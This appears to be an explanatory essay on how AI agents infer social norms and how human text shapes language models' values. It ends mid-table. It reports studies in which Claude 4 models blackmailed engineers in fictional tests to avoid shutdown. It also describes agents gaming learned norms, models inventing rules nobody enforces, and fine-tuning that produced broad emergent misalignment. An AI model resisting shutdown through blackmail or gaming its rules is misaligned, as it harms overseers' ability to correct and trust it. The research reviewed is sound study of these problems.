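One way to infer the norms people follow is to write candidate norms as logical rules and check them against people's behaviour. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function that takes everything someone has done so far and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. A prohibition specifies an action and a result that must not follow from it, such as stepping onto a square that has apples on it and belongs to someone else. An obligation specifies a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% polluted, the cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

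The simplest way to fit such rules is to list the candidates and delete any that people break without being punished. This works perfectly in a community that punishes every violation, because one unpunished violation is enough to rule a candidate out. But on the Dutch wards, where staff mostly skipped the hand-washing, an observer using this method would probably delete the hygiene rule within minutes.

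People can read and correct explicit rules. But Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that engineers often have to write such rules by hand, and that logical methods struggle in large and uncertain environments. Alcaraz also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms it has learned. For example, a robot forbidden to cross in front of a television that is switched on could switch it off first. A learned rule may fit all the observed behaviour and still miss the purpose behind it, which here is to let people watch their programme.

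Another approach is to infer constraints, which are things people won't do even when they would gain by it. Li and colleagues cite 2019 work by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, who look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. The observer has to assume what people want, then look for actions that would help them achieve it but that they never take. Suppose carers with trays want only to save time and follow the noisy-choice model with β = 0.2. Going round the chairs takes 7 seconds longer than crossing in front of the television, so they should go round about 20% of the time. The chance of a carer going round on exactly nine trips out of ten would then be about four in a million, so a rule against crossing explains the video far better.

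These methods generally assume that demonstrators obey the constraints, but the carer crossed once. A strict rule makes that trip impossible, so the observer must either reject the rule or allow for lapses.

Bayesian methods allow for lapses by asking how probable the evidence would be with the norm and without it:

odds on the norm afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | norm) / P(evidence | no norm)

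Suppose a dining room has two doors, and five people in a row leave by the right-hand one. If 50% of people would use that door without a norm and 95% would if a norm required it, five such exits in a row are about 25 times as likely under the norm (0.95⁵/0.5⁵). An observer who began with even odds should now assign the norm a probability of about 0.96.

This depends heavily on how people would behave without the norm. Suppose the right-hand door is also nearer, so that 95% would use it anyway. The same five people then prove nothing, and the observer has to wait for someone to use the other door. Suppose also that a breach of the norm draws a scolding 60% of the time, and that without a norm someone at the left-hand door would still get one 2% of the time for some unrelated reason:

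| What the observer sees | Probability with the norm | Probability without it | Belief in the norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people use the right-hand door; both are equally near | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Five people use the right-hand door; it is nearer | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| One person uses the left-hand door and gets a scolding; the right-hand one is nearer | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.97 |
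| One person uses the left-hand door and nobody reacts; the right-hand one is nearer | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.29 |

Seeing one person scolded for using a door is stronger evidence of a norm than seeing any number of people use a more convenient one, since they may have chosen it for convenience. A lack of scolding is weaker evidence that no norm exists, because people often let violations pass.

The calculation for the five people also assumes that each chose independently, but people leaving a dining room together may well copy one another. If the last four copied the first, the five choices count as only one observation, and the belief rises only to about 0.66.

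The observer must also decide when to act on a norm that may not exist. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's theory, an agent multiplies the penalty for a violation by the probability that the norm is real. If the tray robot loses 20 points for a scolding and 7 more points by going round than by crossing, it should go round whenever it gives the norm a probability above 35%. So an agent can reasonably follow a rule that it thinks probably doesn't exist, if it loses little by following it.

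### Learning too many norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested Bayesian learning in a simulated community that picked apples beside a river, where pollution slowed the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including ones about cleaning the river and paying the cleaner. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, assuming that everyone else knew and mostly followed the same norms. As it watched, it updated the probability it gave each of 68 candidate norms, and it adopted a norm once that probability reached 0.95.

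By the end, the newcomer had found 83% of the real norms on average. But only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine that nobody held. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the adopted norms were real. The simulation had no sanctions, but the newcomer still learned far faster than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error, which need millions of steps.

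Some of the false norms came from mistaking circumstances for rules. For example, the cleaner kept the river's pollution below 55%, so the newcomer never saw anyone move at higher levels and concluded that doing so was forbidden. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. The newcomer judged each candidate as if it were the only norm, which kept the calculation manageable. But a duty to clean at 30% pollution predicts much the same behaviour as a duty to clean at 40%, so evidence for one also counted as evidence for the other. A learner that considered the candidates together could recognise that it doesn't need the second rule if the first already explains the cleaning.

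The newcomer also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but this meant chasing the cleaner, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer still gave this norm a probability of only 0.4. It mistook a norm that was hard to follow for one that didn't exist. A robot would likely make the same mistake on a hospital ward where rushed staff skip hand-washing.

Obligations attached to a role also did not reliably survive when agents had limited lifespans and new ones had to learn from old ones, even with lifespans of 600 steps. This was partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps. When three agents started with no norms, they converged on a shared set of norms, many of them silly. These agents were built to want to comply, so they would keep to a useless rule once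 they believed in it.

Sanctions could correct some of these errors. It is evidence against the supposed rule if someone moves while the river is filthy and nobody objects, and evidence for a duty to pay if the other agents scold a farmer who doesn't. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions both show that a norm exists and give a reason to comply with it, and their theory could be extended to include them.

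### NormGym

NormGym, the simulated community from Li and colleagues, does have sanctions, so it can test the normative competence of language models. Noticing a sanction is easy there, because of the red cross. Working out which conduct drew it is harder. The 50 hidden norms fall into four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where anyone may go, such as leaving only by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
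- Coordination norms (16) prescribe the shape of a queue, such as one that starts with a step to the left.
- Allocation norms (11) share out seats, doors and space, for example by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

The newcomer spends its 200 steps of interaction in a café with other agents. Most of them know the norm, but one doesn't and simply takes the shortest path, so there are breaches to learn from. At each step the newcomer states what it thinks the norm is. Its last statement then goes with it into new episodes, where it must run two errands, such as reaching a seat and then leaving, without a single breach. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route breaks the norm, and no newcomer can pass by luck. The table gives the percentage of episodes passed:

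| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All | All, in a new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human runs | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

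The two leading models did almost as well in a building they had never seen, so they had learned more than a route. Four small open models passed at most 4% of the episodes. Li and colleagues also trained neural networks from scratch by trial and error, with a million steps for each norm. The better design passed 12.7% of episodes in the café and 2.0% elsewhere. With penalties, these networks mostly failed even to finish their errands, though one always finished when the researchers removed the penalties. The networks may have learned that doing very little is the safest way to obey an unknown rule.

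The human score shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well they usually do. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, and Li and colleagues report the best of about four attempts at each norm. The models' scores are averages, so the gap between 55.3% and 88% overstates the difference between people and models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, whose scores don't seem to be public yet.

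Most of the learning happened in the first 50 steps. After that, the stronger models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions, but their stated beliefs hardly improved. They learned mainly from their own violations. GPT-5.6 Sol falsely believed that agents must stay a certain distance from anyone in another social group, and it kept this belief through 173 moves that contradicted it. One such move was enough to refute the belief, because every real breach in NormGym draws a cross.

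Some of this asymmetry is to be expected, because a newcomer that acts on its current belief and still gets a cross learns that the belief is wrong or incomplete, while someone else's cross may fit what it already thinks. The set-up may also have contributed, since the prompt included a written notice when the model had been sanctioned, and the model's memory recorded this for each recent step. But neither reason explains why the models learned almost nothing from seeing others comply.

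Training a model on similar tasks helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with three café episodes for each norm. The untrained model passed none of the 51 tests. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves raised this to seven passes (13.7%), while training on any single task gave 3.9% or less. The trained model still barely changed its beliefs after watching others. This is little evidence of how the same training would affect a much larger model.

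### Do the models mistake habits for norms?

A newcomer could also pass NormGym by copying whatever the others do. To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol did this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The agents either left by the same door or paused after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms.

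This seems to conflict with Wynn and colleagues' finding that language models copied a group's unenforced quirks. One difference is that a red cross appears at the moment of the breach and agents never get one for following the habit, whereas the refusals in Wynn and colleagues' debates rarely showed whether the norm or a quirk mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than those in the quirk tests, and Li and colleagues chose norms that it had already mastered.

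Both failures involved norms that forbade using a particular door. In one, even a strong model wrongly took the other agents' habitual pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

The models also invented rules when nobody had planted a habit. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when there was only one. Of the rules it stated, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% only restated its instructions. In one case it described a queue correctly, then added an exit route and several no-go areas that didn't exist. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 34% of the stated rules were correct or partly correct. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, including its own, so the percentages are approximate.

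NormGym's main score hardly penalises a newcomer for following norms that don't exist. A newcomer that follows the real norm and three imaginary ones still passes if it finishes its errands within 100 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also picked up false norms, and they noticed only because they counted those as well as the real ones. The distractor test is fair evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't simply imitate, but it doesn't show that strong models can cleanly separate what a community enforces from what its members happen to do.

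### What the simulations leave out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities have several norms at once, that these change, and that feedback is noisy. Real sanctions can also arrive late. A resident's daughter may write to complain a week after a visit, by which time the robot has made hundreds of trips with trays. The robot then has the same difficulty linking the complaint to what it did as the agents that felt the poison 100 steps after eating the berry. Staff may also complain to the manager instead of scolding the robot.

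Learning from punishment is in one respect easier in real life, because people often say what they object to. A newcomer who hears "We were watching that" knows what the offence was, but would have to guess from a red cross. *Punish and Voice* (2013) reports that punishment increases cooperation among people when it comes with a statement of the norm.

A learner that assumes norms are fixed will be slow to notice a change. Suppose the home had a rule about the right-hand door, the doors are equally near, and the robot has watched 50 people obey. The home then drops the rule, and half of the people use each door. If the robot counts every observation equally, it will need to see about 39 more people before it calculates that the rule is as likely to be gone as in force. If it had watched 500 people obey, it would need to see nearly 390 more. Engineers can reduce this delay by giving old observations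 less weight. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that can't discard outdated norms quickly may perpetuate them. The Knight essay proposes, among other things, institutions that AI systems could consult about the current norm.

Some conduct has no fixed rule to infer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where a pedestrian and a driver both want to cross a junction first. They compared good encounters with bad ones and found that encounters went well when the outcome became clear early, when one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and when both recognised who had the advantage. Language models given these principles either collided less or crossed first more often, depending on the model. A smaller system built on the same principles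 scored 43% more in live play than pairs of people did. No bystander punished anyone in this game, so these principles are hardly norms in Hadfield and Weingast's terms. But a robot in a corridor needs to learn them too, and it can't learn them from NormGym's scripted agents, which don't negotiate.

NormGym's newcomer also can't punish anyone, because it can only move or wait. Li and colleagues count sanctioning others as part of normative competence, and a new member of staff eventually has to remind visitors about the rules. Norms about sanctioning differ between societies, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that people adjust how they punish by watching others do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, joined a community and ignored its silly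 rules. People might then see less enforcement and lose confidence that others will uphold the important rules. The paper's simulations didn't include such agents, and it is unclear whether people would interpret a car ignoring a rule in the same way as a neighbour ignoring it.

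## How human writing passes values to language models

NormGym had to use arbitrary rules because language models already know so many ordinary ones from text. But knowing that people disapprove of queue-jumping is different from tending not to jump queues, and text could pass on either or both.

### Predicting the next word as imitation

Because pretraining uses the same loss as behavioural cloning, a pretrained model is an imitator of writers. The tray robot copied one carer, while a language model trains on the work of millions of people who would continue the same sentence differently. The best possible predictor would use every clue about who is writing:

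P(next word | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next word | writer, text)

The sum runs over the kinds of people who might have written the text. Training favours anything that approximates this formula, although nobody programs it into the model. Suppose a text begins "Hand hygiene on our ward is". It may come from a manager's report (70% likely), where the next word is "excellent" 40% of the time, or from a nurse's message to a friend (30% likely), where it is "excellent" 2% of the time. The right prediction for "excellent" is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 29%. If the text had opened with a swear word, the nurse would be the more likely writer and the probability would fall towards 2%.

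In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pretrained model to an author who has to understand many characters. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and Anthropic's pretrained model has him give her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some understanding of rivalry and betrayal, but it doesn't make the model disloyal, since the same model could continue a story about a loyal friend just as well. It makes little sense to ask what such a model values until something determines which character it is writing.

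### Narrowing many characters to one

Developers give the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have it predict the Assistant's lines. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most probable continuation. Post-training changes the model itself. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines a character the model could already write, a view they call the persona selection model.

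Some odd behaviour supports the idea that language models pick up patterns from the human writing they are trained on. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model in charge of a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock goal of dangerous AIs in writing about AI takeover. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded this answer, so it very probably came from pretraining text.

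### Bad advice that spreads

If post-training shapes a whole character, training a model on one kind of bad conduct might affect all its other conduct. Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

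Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 prompts, counting a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

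Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so the model must already have been able to behave badly in a general way. About 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model that had trained on insecure code.

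Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then sampled 30 replies to each of eight open-ended questions. Between 17% and 35% of the replies were misaligned, compared with at most 0.5% after training on good answers from the same fields. Most replies from the badly trained models were still acceptable, so the training had not fully replaced their earlier behaviour.

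### Why narrow training spreads

Marks and colleagues explain this by character inference. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give this answer to this question, and they predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. A simplified calculation shows how a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose the model could write three kinds of programmer, and that each example is insecure code given to someone who didn't ask for it:

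| | Honest and skilled | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at first | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of writing such code | 1% | 30% | 60% |
| Probability after 5 examples | about 0 | 61% | 39% |
| Probability after 10 examples | about 0 | 5% | 95% |

A model that fine-tuning has led to predict text by a malicious programmer will also predict malicious answers about money and medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly interprets fine-tuning as revising the model's estimate of what kind of author produced the data.

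One experiment supports this explanation particularly well. Researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for insecure code, and the misalignment no longer spread. An honest programmer would also write such code on request, perhaps for a lesson on security, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. However, the model may merely have learned to write insecure code when asked.

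Evidence from inside the models also supports this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into simpler patterns called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found one that was active in every misaligned model they examined. In pretraining text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in misaligned models improved their replies.

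Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of writing that produces such features by measuring how strongly each of a million web documents activated them. Many of the documents with the strongest activation were about villains, domination or abuse, while others shared only a mocking or cynical tone. Blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters were common among them. The documents came from an open collection because the models' developers don't disclose their training data, so they may only resemble the text that produced the features.

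They then fine-tuned models on the human-written documents themselves, which mostly made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent replies 32% of the time. But training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned replies, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0% misaligned replies in the same model. Both the content of the documents and the format of the training data therefore affected misalignment.

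Training on some kinds of human writing can make a language model broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Models trained on the most downvoted answers became broadly misaligned, and so did models trained on the most upvoted answers, though to a lesser degree.

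Character inference doesn't easily explain the result for the popular answers, because answers from a helpful chemist don't suggest a villain. The result fits better with a second explanation, that fine-tuning on almost anything new undoes some of the earlier safety training and the model drifts back towards what it learned in pretraining. But forgetting can't fully explain the misalignment either. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It had little to forget and had not been broadly misaligned before, but fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the normal version.

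A third explanation is that the network represents bad medical advice and other harmful text with similar internal patterns, so a change that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable. This is hard to distinguish from character inference by experiment, because a "character" inside a network may be just a group of patterns that tend to occur together.

It is also unclear that the misaligned models have one consistent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding that a question's distance from the fine-tuning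 data predicts how harmful the reply will be, and that the pattern is different when researchers simply tell a model to play an evil persona. Character inference predicts very little if it can accommodate any mixture of what models say and do, for example by counting hypocrisy as a character.

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is, and one of their tests is evidence against its simplest version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a task the model tends to choose, and tails meant one it tends to avoid, such as helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such messages, its pretrained version gave the two about equal chances, as a neutral imitator of the user would. Post-training therefore seems to have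 given the model preferences that affect its output even when it isn't writing the Assistant's lines.

Character inference probably explains much of the direction in which bad conduct spreads, with forgetting adding to the effect. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4o and open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, so it is less certain how far bad conduct would spread in today's strongest models.

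### Traits that pass through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
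2. Throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest, without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model that favors cats often outputs "cat". Character inference doesn't obviously explain this, because no reader could tell from a list of numbers that its author loves cats. One hypothesis is that a model can't make certain numbers more probable without also making certain unrelated words more probable, since the same internal parts produce both. Training the student on the teacher's numbers would then unintentionally make "cat" more probable too.

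Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with other animals and found the effect fragile. Before training, a small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in as much as 50.4% of replies when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"), but in only 12.9% without it. The effect also depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. It was strongest with add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

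Their title overstates this a little. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA was responsible there. Engineers also use LoRA widely, so its side effects can still do harm. Subliminal learning is a reason for care when one model trains on another's output. It is much less relevant to human writing, which doesn't come from a near-copy of the student model.

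### What texts about AI teach an AI

Post-training soon teaches a model that the Assistant is an AI, so what people have written about AI might affect it more than other text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model had ordinary text, and another had text without most of its discussion of AI. Two more had ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written stories, articles and papers, in which AIs either misbehaved or behaved well. The researchers then presented 4,174 scenarios, each with one good and one bad action, and recorded how often each model chose the bad one:

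| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in scenarios that none of the added documents covered, and the effect remained after both models went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples then chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

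The evidence that stories about bad AIs produce bad AIs is weaker. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% may mean that the models had no settled tendency. After post-training, the model with extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the ordinary one.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The team added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. The documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions like those above, but less strongly. In most open conversation tests, the model given good examples and the one given bad examples behaved about equally well. When the models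 carried out tasks as agents, neither differed on average from a model trained without the documents.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations where a model had tools and could act, it behaved as its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's written constitution for its models and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

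They also found that training worked better when the examples included the AI's reasons as well as its actions. When Claude Sonnet 4 trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, its rate of misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This is expected if the model infers character from the examples, since an AI that declines may be decent or may just not have noticed the opportunity, and an explanation helps to distinguish the two.

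In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that the documents a model trains on earlier can determine what it learns from ambiguous examples. They fine-tuned two models on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model had first trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The same method, using documents about the reasons for accepting shutdown or replacement, reduced misconduct in two larger models from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%.

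A few clear examples can outweigh a large amount of training text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose crews for fictional trading ships. The models first trained on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, compliance fell to 13%.

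The charter also had two rules that the fine-tuning examples never illustrated. Even when all the examples agreed with the charter, the model followed these two rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. Together, these experiments suggest that text about good conduct works mainly by influencing how a model generalises from later examples, and that it has little effect when those examples clearly contradict it. Baines and colleagues add that the leading companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested.

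### Whose conduct text records

Writing is a skewed sample of human conduct. A care home's handbook tells staff to wash their hands, and an inspector may report a breach, but nobody records every time they skip washing or every time the snack queue forms in its usual place. People write about what went wrong, what they disagree about and what makes a good story. A model trained on text may therefore learn less about ordinary, uncontroversial behaviour, which could be why GPT-4.5 predicted that people would disapprove of reading in church.

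Human writing also contains plenty of bad conduct. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), Sornette, Lera and Wu argue that blackmail by a language model is not a malfunction, because a model that learns how people bargain also learns coercion. Treaties, debt negotiations and take-it-or-leave-it contracts are full of threats from the stronger side. They say post-training makes cooperative patterns more prominent without removing the others, which can return when a lot is at stake and the model has few options.

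This argument isn't backed by measurements, but it plausibly explains where the ability comes from. It explains less about when models use it. If general human bargaining were the main cause, the name of the AI in the scenario should matter little, yet Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under other names. Sornette and colleagues also think the hope of eliminating such behaviour through constraints is largely illusory. Blackmail did fall to nearly zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios. But Sornette and colleagues have a point that such training can be fragile, because Kutasov and colleagues found that this model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

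Societies also differ in how much they write, and pretraining weights them by the amount of text they produce rather than by population. Suppose one country has 10 million people and produces 90% of the text on some question, while another has 90 million people and produces 10%. If 80% of the first country's writing approves of a practice and 30% of the second's does, a model given no information about the writer will predict approval 75% of the time. If approval among each country's people matches approval in its writing, 35% of the combined population approves.

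A good predictor can correct this by moving towards 30% when the question names the second country or is in its language, provided that it has trained on enough of that country's writing. However, much of its training text about the country may come from foreigners, and within any country some people publish a great deal and others nothing. GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour very well, but Americans are among the most heavily documented populations. That result is no reason to expect equal accuracy for people who are described mainly by others.

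Post-training then adds another round of selection. A pretrained model can give either country's answer, but the Assistant usually gives everybody the same one, which the developer's instructions and raters help determine. This may partly explain why the models that Huang and colleagues tested made much more similar choices than people did.

### What models say and what they do

Text records what people say more fully than what they do, so one might expect models to state values better than they act on them. Huang and colleagues' finding of a weak correlation between models' stated values and their actions fits this, although people did only slightly better. Fine-tuning can widen the gap. After the 164 changed examples, Baines and colleagues' model mostly chose profit over the charter, but in conversation it could still report what the charter said and endorsed it about as often as before.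 When they trained another model by reinforcement learning, its written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word before it chose profit. Weckauff and colleagues' harmful models that called themselves aligned are a similar case. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor test of its conduct, as the questionnaires were on the Dutch wards.

What a model says can also change within one conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests, had them discuss the question with another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position. The table shows how often the answer or the action changed:

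| | Answer, after debate | Action, after debate | Answer, after persuasion | Action, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

Both models argued for an assigned side in the debates, while in the persuasion test only one tried to change the other's mind, in this case by presenting information. Stated views tended to change within the first few rounds, while actions changed more as the conversation went on. Reading had a smaller effect. After reading up to 80,000 words by political writers and public figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

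The figures probably exaggerate how unstable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose risky requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. Changing an answer in response to a good argument is also reasonable, but GPT-5 doesn't seem to have been very selective about arguments. It changed its answer 72.7% of the time after being given information and 64.4% after appeals to the views of prominent people. The gap was larger in what Claude Sonnet 4 said (27.2% against 15.1%), but its actions changed slightly more often after the appeals to prominent people.

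All of these models date from 2025, and the values of later models may change less. The change also normally lasts only while the conversation remains in the model's input. An assistant that keeps a memory of earlier sessions could carry the change into the next one, and someone who had tested the model's values at the start would not know that they had changed.

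## Which human conduct is worth learning

Human writing includes blackmail as well as kindness, so whoever trains a model on it has to decide which human conduct the model should reproduce. In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini traces this choice to an old dispute about morality. Plato and Kant held what she calls the Celestial view, that moral truths apply to every being that can reason. On this view, machines should copy people only if people already get morality roughly right, and should otherwise do better. The Organic view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that morality comes from the nature of a particular kind of creature, so a machine that is never born and never ages might properly have a different morality.

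On either view, a machine could end up with a morality that people can't assess. Rini imagines robots that are as careful with sofas as we are with babies, and that explain why in terms that make no sense to us. The robots might have discovered a moral truth or made a bad mistake. We couldn't tell which, and would probably switch them off. It seems more practical to start from conduct that people already recognise as good and ask how much of it would still be good in a machine.

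### Four tests

Conduct seems worth teaching to an advanced AI if it passes four tests:

- People endorse it on reflection, including those on the receiving end.
- It doesn't depend on the actor being weak or easy to punish.
- It still makes sense at an AI's scale and speed.
- An observer can recognise it from evidence.

Requiring endorsement rules out customs that people follow only because others do, such as when parents marry off a daughter they would rather keep in school. The people subjected to a practice need a say because those who benefit from it tend to find it reasonable.

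A care-home robot that was considerate only to avoid being scolded would stop being considerate once nobody could scold it. Some good human conduct also depends on the threat of punishment, and recordings of people who could punish each other won't show how much of it does.

Scale can change an action's effects. Few people mind a neighbour who glances at passers-by from a window, because the neighbour sees one street and soon forgets. A system that watched through every camera in a city and remembered everything would end everyone's privacy, even though each act of watching is the same as the neighbour's. Finally, an observer that can't tell good conduct from an imitation of it may learn the imitation.

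The table applies these tests to ten kinds of conduct. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Conduct | Endorsed on reflection? | If nobody can punish the actor | At an AI's scale | Recognisable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping at a cost | Yes | Often continues | People may come to depend on it | The cost is, the motive less so |
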